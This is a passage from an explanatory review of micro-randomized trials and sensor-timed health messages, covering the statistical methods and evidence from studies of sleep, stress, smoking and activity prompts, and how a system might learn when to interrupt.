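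The model still has to get the form of the effect right. If the effect of suggestions falls in the first week and then levels off, a straight-line model will misdescribe the decline, and centring won't fix that. Newer estimators can reduce the noise further. In data from Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol, Cheng and colleagues' estimators were up to 2.15 times as efficient as the standard ones, so at best a trial could get the same precision from about half as many people.

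### How an average can hide two opposite effects

In a hypothetical trial of an evening reminder to wind down, the assistant sends the reminder at random on half of evenings, and users rate their mood from 1 to 10 the next day. The researchers have data on 100 evenings after a short night's sleep and 100 after a normal one.

| Previous night | Mood without reminder | Mood with reminder | Effect |
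|---|---|---|---|
| Short (100) | 6.5 | 6.8 | +0.3 |
| Normal (100) | 7.1 | 7.0 | −0.1 |
| All (200) | 6.8 | 6.9 | +0.1 |

Sending the reminder only after short nights would give an average mood of 6.95. A team that looked only at the bottom row would send it every evening, which would give 6.9 with twice as many interruptions. In the notation above, with S = 1 for a short night, the effect is −0.1 + 0.4S. The 0.4 is the useful number for designing a rule because it measures how much the effect differs between short nights and other nights.

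The pooled effect also depends on how often people sleep badly. If only one night in five were short, the pooled effect would be 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, and the same reminder would look slightly harmful. Two trials could easily produce different results on whether a message works just because their participants slept differently.

Suppose the watch mislabels one in five short nights as normal and one in five normal nights as short. The effect would then appear to be +0.22 after nights labeled short and −0.02 after nights labeled normal, so the harm would almost disappear. Those are still the right figures for writing a decision rule, because the assistant will only have the watch's label to go on. But they understate how much the reminder helps someone who really slept badly.

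And 200 evenings are far too few. If mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the +0.3 estimate is also about 0.3. The researchers would need roughly 800 evenings after short nights to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and more to show that it differs from the effect after normal nights.

### Balancing stressed and unstressed minutes

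*Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial for people quitting smoking, who may need help most when they are stressed but also be least able to use it then. The plan was for 75 adult smokers to wear a chest band and two wristbands for four days before quitting and ten days after. The cStress algorithm would classify each minute as probably stressed or probably not. A prompt would then invite the person to open one of three apps, for riding out a mood, rethinking a negative thought or meditating.

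Drawing with the same probability in every minute would have wasted much of the trial, because stress is fairly rare. If a tenth of the available minutes were stressed and each person got three prompts a day, only about three of the 30 prompts over ten days would arrive during stress. The team therefore stratified the draws, setting separate probabilities for stressed and unstressed minutes so that each kind would get an average of 1.5 prompts a day. After someone smoked again, the average in stressed minutes dropped to one a day, because physiological stress episodes become less common after a lapse.

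The rules for availability were stricter than in HeartSteps. The software made a draw only in the middle of an episode it could classify, and only if the person wasn't driving, the phone had more than 10% battery left, and the person had received no survey in the last ten minutes and no prompt in the last hour.

Because of that last condition, somebody who gets a prompt at three o'clock can't get another before four, but somebody who gets nothing at three might get one at twenty past. A plain comparison would therefore be partly between help now and help a little later. *The Stratified Micro-Randomized Trial Design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which grew out of this smoking study, instead compares a prompt now and none for the next hour with no prompt now or in the next hour. The more such a hypothetical schedule differs from what happened in the trial, the fewer stretches of data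 resemble it, and the required sample can become impossibly large.

Battalio and colleagues chose a longer window for the final protocol, two hours after the draw. The primary outcome is whether cStress classifies the person as stressed in that window, with physical activity as a separate category. The trial therefore uses cStress both to choose the moments and to measure the results, which could make the prompts look more effective than they are. cStress relies partly on breathing patterns, and one of the apps offers guided breathing, which might lower the score directly without making anyone feel better. The secondary outcome is smoking in the same two hours. The software detects it partly from self-reports, so it is a useful check on the primary outcome.

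### How many people does a trial need?

To set the sample size for a simple MRT, researchers choose the smallest effect worth detecting and estimate how often people will be available and how the effect will change over time. Klasnja and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a small average effect, 0.10 standard deviations, in HeartSteps. They needed 43 participants if people were available half the time and 33 if people were available 70% of the time. An ordinary trial would need thousands of people to detect a difference that small between two groups.

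The sample size calculation assumed that the suggestions would have no effect on the first day and their largest effect halfway through the trial. Instead, the effect was largest at the start and then faded. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it shows how much guesswork goes into choosing a sample size for the first trial of a new kind of message.

Stratified trials are harder to plan because earlier prompts may change how often people are stressed, and so how many later draws take place. Dempsey and colleagues solve this by simulation. They model how stress comes and goes, using data from smokers who were trying to quit and received no prompts. They then add the effect they hope to find and simulate the trial many times with different numbers of participants. Finally, they change the model in plausible ways to check that the number they chose is still large enough.

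This method became available too late for Sense2Stop to use. The team chose a sample size of 75, which was at the upper end of the range in earlier sensor studies, and their protocol makes no allowance for dropouts or for how often people would be available. Battalio and colleagues judged that extending the simulation to their full design would be too complex, so they did not calculate the chance of detecting a difference between prompts in stressed and unstressed minutes. The purpose of the trial is to test for that difference, and if it found none, it would be hard to tell whether timing is unimportant or the study was too small.

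### Several options and a yes-or-no outcome

The email example has three options rather than two, and its proximal outcome, regret by morning, is a yes or a no. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, extend the method to this kind of case. For each option k they define the effect as

log [ chance of "yes" after option k ÷ chance of "yes" after no action ]

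again among available people and after the trial's own earlier draws. Suppose users regret 20% of emails that the assistant sends as asked, 15% when it has offered a softer draft and 10% when it has offered to wait. Relative to simply sending, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.5. The ratio between the two offers is 0.67, which researchers can get by subtracting one logarithm from the other. Like its predecessor for numerical outcomes, the estimator tolerates a poor model of how often people would say yes anyway.

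Lin and Qian also give a sample size formula for testing whether any option has an effect and whether two active options differ. Telling two offers apart is often harder, because the difference between them may be smaller than the effect of either. Each extra option also divides the same evenings into smaller groups. MiWaves, a trial of an app for young adults who use cannabis, had seven options at each decision point: no message and six types of message.

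### Carry-over, missing answers and long-term goals

Messages can still affect behaviour after the window for measuring the proximal outcome has closed. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores a lunchtime suggestion to walk to a salad bar, then remembers it the next day and goes. If the app sends nothing that second day, her steps count towards "no suggestion" and make suggestions look less effective than they are. Irritation can also carry over. The causal excursion effect averages over these delayed effects without removing them, which is another reason not to read it as the benefit of having the app. Researchers can estimate delayed effects by using a longer window, but later messages will then account for more of what happens in it.

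Missing answers are a bigger problem when the outcome is mood, because people answer surveys more often when they feel good, as King and colleagues found. If a reminder annoys people who are already low and they skip the next day's question, the average of the remaining answers rises, and the reminder appears to improve mood. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials*, use one model to predict which answers will be missing and another to predict the answers themselves. Their estimate is sound in large samples if either model is correct, provided that answers are "missing at random", which means that recorded information explains the gaps. That condition fails if someone doesn't reply because of a bad mood that nothing else in the data reveals. The Sense2Stop protocol handles missing sensor data with a cruder check, repeating the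 analysis with every missing minute counted as stressed and then with every one counted as calm. If the conclusion is the same in both cases, it doesn't depend on what the missing minutes were.

The most basic limit is that success in the next half hour may not add up to anything. A person who walks after a suggestion may skip her usual walk in the evening. An MRT has no group that goes without messages for six weeks, so the obvious comparison isn't available. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, asks how much one message changes an outcome at the end of the study:

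τ(t) = E[ Y(message at t) − Y(no message at t) ]

Here Y is the distal outcome. In both cases everything before and after decision point t follows the trial's usual random schedule, and if the person is unavailable at t, she gets no message either way. Unlike the proximal effect, τ includes the message's effect on later opportunities. Suppose a message adds 10 steps to the final daily count but makes one person in five switch off the next message. The app would have sent that next message with a probability of 0.6, and it would have added 20 steps. The first message's distal effect is then 10 − 20 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 7.6 steps.

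Qian applied this to HeartSteps, with average daily steps in week six as the distal outcome and the suggestions from the first five weeks as the treatment. On average, one opportunity to send a suggestion added an estimated 69 steps a day in week six, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245. The estimate was 344 steps for the first decision point and fell by 3.4 with each later one, but the intervals for both numbers also include zero. Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter more for forming a habit, and recommends concentrating support early. That's a reasonable hypothesis for the next trial, but the evidence for it is weak. If the effects accumulated, 69 steps for each of 175 decision points, with a suggestion at 60% of them, would mean that the app raised people's daily count by over 7,000 steps, an implausible effect for a few notifications a day. Either the effects don't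 accumulate this way or the estimate is mostly noise, and a trial of 37 people is too small to tell which.

Researchers therefore still need an ordinary randomized trial after the MRT. They can hold the MRT's decision rule fixed, give the finished program to half of a new group, and compare the two halves' long-term results, as Battalio and colleagues planned to do for smoking relapse.

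## Do messages timed to sleep, stress or mood help?

Messages timed to sleep, stress or mood probably help a little, but few trials have tested whether the timing contributes to the benefit. Three claims are easy to confuse: that messages help on average, that a person's state changes how much a message helps, and that choosing moments by state works better than sending the same messages on a fixed schedule or at random. The third claim matters most for an assistant connected to a watch.

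Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others. If a reminder adds ten minutes of sleep after a short night and five after a normal one, the user's state changes the reminder's effect, but the assistant should still send it every evening because it helps in both cases. A program can also easily do better than no program even if its timing contributes nothing.

### Medical interns did better with messages only after bad weeks

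The best evidence that state matters comes from the Intern Health Study, which follows doctors through their stressful first year of residency. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a 26-week micro-randomized trial with 1,565 interns in 2018. Each week, an app randomly assigned each intern to receive messages about mood, activity or sleep, or no messages. In weeks with messages, it sent one at 3 p.m. on about half of the days. Interns rated their mood each evening, and a Fitbit recorded their steps and sleep.

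The messages alternated between tips ("Treat yourself to your favorite meal. You've earned it!") and short summaries of the intern's data. The researchers randomized by the week because they doubted that one notification would change much for a busy intern. They asked whether the effect of a week of messages depended on how the previous week had gone. In the table, the mood row covers messages of any kind, the steps row covers activity messages and the sleep row covers sleep messages.

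| Outcome | Effect after a bad week | Effect after a good week | Cutoff the researchers suggest | Middle half of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | +0.19 points (previous mood 3) | −0.12 points (previous mood 9) | 7 | 6.5 to 8.0 |
| Daily steps | +165 (previous average 5,625) | −60 (previous average 12,100) | 10,614 | 6,193 to 10,050 |
| Nightly sleep | +8 minutes (previous average 5 hours) | −5 minutes (previous average 8 hours) | 6.9 hours | 6.0 to 7.25 hours |

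The pattern is the same in all three rows. Bad weeks tend to be followed by better ones with or without messages, and the trial compared the two conditions, so this tendency can't explain the result.

The effects are small, though, and the largest ones come from unusual weeks. Mood averaged 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a week at mood 3 is about three standard deviations below normal. On the same fitted line, the effect of messages ranges from about +0.01 to −0.07 points for the middle half of weeks. NeCamp and colleagues found evidence that messages lowered mood slightly on average. Activity messages raised average step counts and sleep messages lengthened average sleep, both by small amounts.

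Interns often skipped the mood question or left the Fitbit off, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The mood and sleep findings held when they filled the gaps differently, but the finding about steps did not. The harm after good weeks is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it comes from fitting a straight line. When the researchers allowed the relationship to curve, the effects on steps and sleep after good weeks were close to zero instead of negative. They don't mention a similar correction for mood.

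NeCamp and colleagues suspect that the wording of messages explains why they might lower the mood of someone who is doing well. Every message urged improvement, which may annoy an intern who already sleeps enough and feels fine. Some of the data summaries were probably discouraging too, such as one showing that the average intern's mood falls by 7.5% once the year begins. For the next year's interns, the team planned separate messages about keeping up good habits.

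The topic of the messages made little difference to mood. After a week at mood 3, mood messages raised the next week's average by 0.19 points, activity messages by 0.16 and sleep messages by 0.23. If the specific advice caused the improvement, mood messages would probably have raised mood the most. Perhaps any friendly contact helps a little in a bad week.

These results apply only partly to an assistant that reads a watch. The interns reported their own mood, and no system inferred it. Their mood was also averaged over the previous week, and every message arrived at the same time of day. The trial therefore supports paying attention to how someone's week has gone, but it provides no evidence about whether to message them as soon as their stress score rises.

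### How much would a better rule gain?

NeCamp and colleagues propose sending messages only when the previous week's average falls below the cutoffs in the table. No intern received messages under such a rule, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect on mood. If weekly mood followed a normal distribution with the trial's mean and standard deviation, sending messages every week would lower mood by about 0.03 points on average. Sending them only after weeks for which the fitted line predicts a benefit would raise it by about 0.02 points.

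The state-based rule does best, but its advantage over sending no messages is a little more than 1% of a standard deviation, too small for any intern to notice. The same rule might help more with better messages, and people in serious trouble would benefit more than the average suggests.

The same calculation for sleep gives a gain of about three minutes a night for the rule and one minute for sending sleep messages every week. If the curved relationship is closer to the truth and the messages do nothing after good weeks, the rule adds no sleep compared with sending them every week. It would still spare people some useless notifications, which is a decent reason to adopt it. But a person's state can change the effect of a message even when timing messages by state doesn't improve the result.

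### Larger effects on sleep, for about a week

A much smaller trial in Japan found much larger effects on sleep. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* (Takeuchi, Ishizawa and colleagues, 2024), 182 workers first wore a wristband for two weeks. An algorithm divided those with enough data into 73 people with fairly steady sleep and 67 with irregular sleep. The researchers then invited all of the irregular sleepers and 33 of the steady ones to a second two-week study. Of these 100, 81 took part, and the analysis covers 67 of them.

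Each day around noon, the system estimated how long the person had slept and decided at random, with a 50% chance, whether to send a message. The message told people how many minutes more or less than their average they had slept, and asked them to stabilize their habits using sleep guidelines they had already received.

On the first day, a message lengthened the following night's sleep by an estimated 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 71 minutes. The effect then shrank by about four minutes a day. In a second statistical model, which did not assume a steady decline, the effect ended at about seven days. If the decline was steady, the average gain over the two weeks was about 14 minutes a night, and messages in the last few days slightly shortened sleep.

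Only irregular sleepers seem to have benefited. They slept an estimated 59 minutes longer on the first day, while steady sleepers slept an estimated one minute less. Both estimates are imprecise, and by a rough calculation the difference between them is only just statistically significant. People slept 68 minutes longer on the first day after learning that they had slept less than usual, but learning that they had slept more than usual did not reliably change their sleep the next night.

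These results agree in direction with the interns', since messages about sleep helped most when people were sleeping badly. But irregular sleep is more of a lasting trait than a passing state. An assistant could identify irregular sleepers once, from two weeks of data, and then decide whether to offer them feedback. That would be a good use of a watch, and it wouldn't require judging each night separately.

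The effect may be overestimated. The main analysis used 494 nights, about half of those possible, and estimates from small trials with wide intervals often shrink in larger ones. People also slept less on average during the trial than in the two weeks before it. Takeuchi and colleagues suggest this was because work schedules had changed during the pandemic. That could be right, and such a change wouldn't bias the comparison between nights with and without a message.

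The program aimed to make sleep steadier, and the irregular sleepers' hours did become less variable. This is weak evidence that the program worked, because the second study had no group that went without messages for the whole two weeks. The researchers had also selected these people because they slept irregularly during one fortnight, and some would probably have slept more regularly in the next one anyway.

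Takeuchi and colleagues also estimate that the messages improved mood the next morning by lengthening sleep, at least in the first week. They assume that a message affects mood only through sleep. The false-feedback experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people with insomnia reported worse days after hearing that they had slept badly. A message could worsen someone's mood in the afternoon even if it added half an hour of sleep that night.

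### Does a sensed moment work better than a random one?

None of these results show that a system should wait for a particular moment. The direct test is to compare support offered at moments a sensor picks with the same support offered at random moments. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two such trials, mostly with students.

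The participants wore a heart sensor. On the first day, the software learned how each person's heart rate variability changed with movement. For the next three days, it sent a prompt whenever, in 13 of the last 28 minutes, variability had been clearly lower than movement could explain. It also sent prompts at random times. After every prompt, participants rated their stress from 1 to 5, did a one-minute exercise and rated their stress again.

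In the first trial, 60 people breathed slowly for a minute, and their stress ratings fell by an average of 0.12 points. In the second, 50 people paid attention either to their breathing or to a nearby object, and ratings fell by 0.07 points. Neither trial found that the drop depended on whether the exercise was timed by the sensor or at random, and the results for brooding thoughts were similar. The exercises seem to have been about equally useful at any time, if at all. Both trials compared ratings before and after an exercise but had no comparison without one, so people may have given a slightly lower rating the second time regardless of the exercise.

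The null result from the first trial is weak evidence, because 40 of the 60 participants never received a sensor-triggered prompt. The second trial is more informative, because 44 of 50 people received at least one, and the average was 14 per person.

The timing did affect heart rate variability, which rose roughly 10% more in the ten minutes after an exercise when the prompt was triggered than when it was random. Some of this difference is expected, because an unusually low reading tends to recover by itself. To check for this, the researchers looked at moments that met the trigger rule but had not led to a prompt, and found a smaller recovery. The check is sensible but imperfect, because the software withheld some of those prompts when it had sent another within the past hour, so the moments may have differed in other ways.

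The sensor-triggered exercises therefore improved the sensor's reading more than they improved how people felt. This fits with Siepe and colleagues' finding that heart data was a very poor guide to how stressed their students felt. A company that judged its assistant by heart rate variability would conclude that the timing worked, even though users' own reports of stress would not support that conclusion.

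Choosing the right exercise may matter more than choosing the right moment. In *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024), stress fell by an average of 0.39 points on a seven-point scale after randomly chosen exercises, and by 0.64 after exercises that a system had matched to the person's preferences and context. Because the system used both, the difference could come entirely from giving people exercises they liked.

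### When the sensor misses the state it is looking for

A trial can't test state-based timing if the sensors don't detect the state. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), 38 people wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors for the two weeks around the day they quit smoking. The researchers planned to randomize support at moments of high and low negative affect, and at moments when people were or were not smoking. The support was either an encouraging message or a short mindfulness exercise, such as noticing where in the body one feels the breath. The cStress algorithm was supposed to detect high negative affect, and a second algorithm to detect smoking from breathing and hand movements.

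Both detectors failed, even though the team had tested the app extensively. The cutoff for high negative affect was too strict, and the software had the wrong settings for the orientation of the wrist sensors. Participants completed only six surveys after a detected moment of high negative affect and five after detected smoking, together less than 2% of all surveys. The researchers dropped these surveys and compared support with no support in the remaining moments, which the software had labelled as calm or smoke-free. Given the failures, some of those labels were probably wrong too.

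The main analysis covers only the 16 people who wore the sensors on at least 8 of the 14 days and completed at least 60% of the exercises and messages sent to them. In the final week, their negative affect averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after support and 2.07 without it. Negative affect did not differ significantly before quitting or over the full ten days after quitting. Vinci and colleagues suggest that people needed a week of practice before the exercises began to work.

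Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers examined nine outcomes in three periods, which makes 27 comparisons, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.01). If none of the support had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up about a quarter of the time. The tests weren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The random draws make the comparison fair for these 16 people, but they were the most willing participants, and the other 22 might have found the prompts useless or irritating.

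About a third of the 38 participants had stopped smoking by the end of treatment. They also received counselling and nicotine replacement, and the study had no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell whether the messages contributed.

Sense2Stop would have provided a better test because it randomized prompts separately for stressed and unstressed minutes. Its registry entry lists the trial as completed on 1 August 2019 with all 75 planned participants, but gives no results. Although Battalio and colleagues published the protocol in 2021, no paper on the main outcome seems to have appeared. The reason may be ordinary, such as lack of time or trouble with the sensor data. But disappointing results are more likely than good ones to stay unpublished, so the missing outcome is a reason to be a little more doubtful about stress-triggered prompts.

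A larger stress trial may not show whether timing helps either. The protocol *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* describes a study that had enrolled 213 people by June 2023. One group gets standard educational material about stress, and the other gets the same material plus short exercises at moments of individual risk. If the second group does better, the exercises alone may explain the difference, regardless of when people got them. To isolate the effect of timing, the study would need a third group that got the same exercises at random moments.

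### Do the benefits last?

Results were mixed on whether messages keep working. In HeartSteps the effect of activity suggestions faded over six weeks, and in Japan the effect of sleep feedback was gone after one week. Vinci and colleagues found a benefit only in the second week. Among the interns there was no strong evidence that the effect changed over six months. One possible reason is that the interns' app was less demanding. It left some weeks free of messages, sent an average of three or four in each of the other weeks, and took about 16 weeks to start repeating them.

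Messages that keep working from week to week may still not improve long-term health. NeCamp and colleagues found no effect on long-term mental health, which they measured with a standard depression questionnaire. The weekly effects on mood were so small that a long-term effect would have been surprising.

Pooled results are slightly more hopeful. *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) combined 23 studies of mental health and well-being with 2,563 people. On average, the program groups did 0.15 standard deviations better than the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). If outcomes are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from a program group would be doing better than a randomly chosen person from a control group about 54% of the time (51% to 57% across the confidence interval), where 50% would mean no benefit.

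Nine of the studies followed up with participants, after three months on average. The benefit was still statistically significant at one month and at three to six months. Programs shorter than six weeks had much larger lasting effects (0.71 standard deviations), but the interval is wide (0.18 to 1.24). It would be odd if less support produced benefits several times larger than the overall average. With so few studies, differences in participants or control groups could easily explain the result.

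von Lützow and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate to high for missing outcome data and for how well participants stuck to the programs. Missing data could easily matter for an effect this small, since people who got nothing out of an app may also have ignored its final survey.

The analysis is evidence that such programs help on average, but it can't show how much timing contributes because it combines just-in-time adaptive interventions with ecological momentary interventions, a broader category of programs that deliver support during daily life and may do so on a fixed schedule. The researchers call for clearer definitions, better-specified decision rules and more carefully chosen control groups.

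The most striking long-term result comes from Quit Sense, a stop-smoking app that reacts to location. Before quitting, users report each cigarette, and the app draws a boundary around every place where they have smoked more than once. After the quit date, if they spend at least five minutes inside a boundary, the app may send advice on coping with cravings there. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, Naughton, Hope and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 209 smokers to receive a link to a National Health Service website, either alone or with an invitation to install the app.

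After six months, 12 of 104 people in the app group (11.5%) had verifiably stopped smoking, compared with 3 of 105 in the other group (2.9%). The odds of success were about 4.6 times higher with the app, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 17. Participants who reported having stopped counted as successes only if they also posted a saliva sample, and only 39% of the expected samples came back usable. The researchers counted everyone else as still smoking. If people in the app group were more willing to post a sample, part of the difference would be an artefact.

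The trial does not isolate the effect of location-based timing, because the control group had no app and Quit Sense also includes a daily morning message, an evening survey, a progress calendar and a library of advice. Three quarters of the people invited to use the app installed it and set a quit date, and about half of those stopped using it within a week. Naughton and colleagues also found no evidence that the app worked in the way they had expected. The groups did not clearly differ in early lapses, use of coping strategies or strength of urges to smoke, which are the things that advice in risky places ought to change first.

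One advantage of Quit Sense over a stress detector is its simple tailoring variable. A phone can locate its owner quite accurately, and the owner has already reported smoking in that place, so the app doesn't have to infer a feeling from a heartbeat.

### Choosing a decision rule without much evidence

In their review of mental health programs, van Genugten and colleagues found that most existing programs chose their rules before anyone had tested them. *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* reports that researchers in the wider field have not yet established any design, and in particular any decision rule, that can be expected to succeed. Some programs offer support at fixed or partly random moments, others after a person reports something stressful, and others when the context suggests a heavy workload. Some send the same message each time, while others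 change the content with the person's state. There is no agreed reason to prefer one of these approaches to another.

Early trials of new rules tend to be too small to improve on this. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* used self-reports to trigger 377 prompts among 25 people over 18 days. Researchers can learn from a trial this size whether people will tolerate the program, and sometimes why a cutoff seems wrong, but they can't compare one cutoff with another.

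Unlike most such cutoffs, the interns' cutoffs come from randomized data on more than a thousand people, but NeCamp and colleagues want further trials to refine and confirm them before anyone uses them widely. A mood cutoff of 7 for overworked young doctors may be wrong for a retired teacher or for a different set of messages.

A proper test would assign people to receive the same messages, timed either by a state-based rule or by a schedule that ignores their state. For effects as small as the interns', this would be very expensive. On the rough figures above, the rule would beat weekly messages by about 0.05 mood points, or 3% of a standard deviation. An ordinary trial would need about 15,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, or fewer if the researchers used earlier ratings to reduce the noise. A company with millions of users could run such a trial fairly easily, but a university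 team could not, and would do better to look first for messages with larger effects.

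## How can a system learn when to interrupt?

A message can only help someone who takes it in, and people leave most prompts unanswered when they arrive. A system can learn fairly quickly when people are likely to answer. Learning which prompts helped is much harder, because a tap comes within seconds, while better sleep or a calmer week may take a month to show up. Designers are therefore tempted to count a tap as a benefit.

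### What predicts an answer

In *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019) followed 189 adults in Switzerland for six weeks. A chatbot called Ally encouraged them to walk more and opened every conversation with a greeting. The researchers counted a person as receptive if they replied within ten minutes. iPhone owners replied that quickly to 21% of greetings and Android owners to 25%, but they eventually answered 72% and 81% respectively.

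People were more likely to reply promptly between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and when they were already using the phone. They were less likely to reply when the battery was full, probably because the phone was on a charger in another room. iPhone owners replied more often while walking than while their phone was still, and older people replied more often than younger ones. A phone can collect most of this without estimating anyone's mood. The study didn't measure mood or stress, and it left out the 14 people who answered the fewest messages.

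These were only correlations, so the team then tested whether an app could use them to choose better moments. Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, gave an English version of Ally to 83 people for three weeks. For each message, the app randomly selected whether to send it at a random time, at a time chosen by a fixed model trained on the earlier Swiss data, or at a time chosen by an adaptive model that combined the Swiss data with the person's own replies.

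| Timing | Messages | Replied within ten minutes | Replied at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,091 | 28% | 66% |
| Fixed model | 691 | 39% | 74% |
| Adaptive model | 241 | 33% | 73% |

The fixed model clearly beat random timing. The adaptive model's advantage in prompt replies was not statistically significant, partly because it had little data. It started only on day eight, each person got at most three greetings a day, and a software fault stopped it from running for some participants. Its rate of prompt replies seemed to rise by about one percentage point a day, but that could easily be chance. For a new user, other people's data is a better starting point than a week of the user's own data.

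People in this study answered a prompt that said "Hello" and their name. Mishra and colleagues say the result may not apply to a prompt that asks for ten deep breaths, and they did not test whether better timing made anyone walk more.

### The moment of need can be a bad moment to interrupt

Künzler and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has an anxiety disorder and is about to give a talk. Her watch can detect her stress, and an app could calm her before the talk or perhaps afterwards. She is least able to use the app's help during the talk, even though that is when she needs it most.

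Some evidence suggests that this is common. An earlier study cited by Künzler and colleagues found that happy or energetic people were more available for prompts than stressed people, and King and colleagues found that people answered more surveys when they felt good. *Under Pressure* (2025), a study of office workers, also notes that stress can have positive effects, so someone working hard to meet a deadline may not want an assistant to intervene.

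A system that learns from replies can end up sending prompts when they help less. Suppose a user answers 40% of prompts on calm evenings and 15% on stressful ones, and that a breathing exercise lowers her stress by 0.1 points on a calm evening and 0.6 on a stressful one. The average benefit per prompt is 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 points on calm evenings and 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 on stressful ones. A system that counts replies as success will shift its prompts to calm evenings, where they do less than half as much good.

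Waiting for a gap between activities may avoid some of this. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* describes a four-week trial with 29 parents of young children, who were most receptive to one-minute exercises between activities, such as just before the children's bedtime routine. An assistant with access to a calendar could find many of these gaps without a stress score.

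### More exercises, but no clear extra relief

*Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of timing stress-reduction exercises among 86 participants over four weeks. One group scheduled its exercises in advance. The other got a prompt whenever the system estimated that stress was high. The prompted group completed significantly more exercises, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much stress fell after an exercise or over the whole study.

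So the sensor would have looked like a success to a company that measured completed exercises, but not to one that measured stress. With about 43 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is large for this field, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the sensor. Participants said the prompts made them feel accountable, but they wanted some control over the timing.

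People's ratings were also a poor guide to what worked. Participants rated low-effort exercises highest, while high-effort ones reduced stress most.

*Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction* (Suh, Howe and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the 1,585 prompts that the sensor-timed group received. The system timed these prompts using a stress score that averaged five signals: emails received, meetings that day, how much of the workday had passed, facial expression and heart rate. After the first week, it compared each person's score and self-reported stress with their own averages from that week. It sent at most four prompts a day, at least two hours apart.

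People completed an exercise after 36% of prompts. Each extra meeting in the surrounding half hour cut the odds of completion by 38%. Meetings also raised the stress score, so the trigger partly steered prompts towards busy days. The odds of completion were 77% higher when someone had postponed the prompt to a time they chose. Some of that difference probably arose because people with no interest in an exercise could ignore the prompt instead of postponing it.

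There is less support here for the idea that people don't answer prompts when they are stressed. Average stress was 2.1 out of 5 just before people began an exercise, compared with 1.7 in the ratings used to trigger prompts. That suggests people accepted the offer more often when they felt worse, although agreeing to a stress exercise may also lead someone to rate their stress higher. Meetings seem to have been the obstacle for these workers, rather than stress.

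People liked 55% of the 521 exercises they rated, but their stress ratings fell after only 29%. Many started with low stress, so their ratings couldn't fall much. Women had about 2.5 times men's odds of liking an exercise but less than half their odds of feeling less stressed afterwards. The group included only 14 women, so this difference may not hold elsewhere, but a system rewarded for how much people liked its exercises would have scored higher with women, even though the exercises reduced their stress less often. This is why Suh and colleagues warn against designing such systems around engagement alone.

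After adjusting for initial stress and other factors, Suh and colleagues found that distraction, the low-effort option, was more likely to lower a person's stress rating than exercises for thinking through a problem. This appears to contradict the original study, in which Howe and colleagues reported the largest reductions from high-effort exercises. Both can be true, because people may choose the high-effort exercises when they are very stressed and their ratings have more room to fall. Suh and colleagues also analyzed only one of the two groups, and they measured whether stress fell, not by how much. I wouldn't base a decision rule on either finding.

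### When sensed timing does help

Sensor timing worked much better in a task where the need was easy to check. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while the system recorded their skin conductance and mouse movements. A model tuned to each person predicted when they were struggling, and a language model then offered a clarification. Each participant also received clarifications with random timing and with timing deliberately adjusted in the wrong direction.

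Well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%. The share of moments when people needed help and did not get it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. Participants also accepted well-timed help most often and rated the system that gave it as more benevolent.

The gap between this result and the workplace study makes sense. A clarification can fix a confusing question immediately, and a correct answer is a good measure of whether it did, but a breathing exercise doesn't remove the seven meetings that caused the stress. People also rarely ask for clarification. Liu and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which fewer than 10% of respondents used it when it was optional.

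### How the later HeartSteps algorithm chose

Reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward, can in principle adapt when a user loses interest in its messages, which a fixed rule cannot do. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) designed such an algorithm for the successor to the first HeartSteps trial. Five times a day it decided whether to send an activity suggestion, and its reward was again the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes.

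The algorithm starts with an estimate of how much a suggestion changes the step count in each situation, and of how uncertain that estimate is. Both starting values come from the first trial's data. At each decision point, the algorithm uses everything it has recorded so far to calculate the probability that a suggestion would help, and sends one with that probability. This method is called Thompson sampling. The algorithm then updates its estimate using the observed steps.

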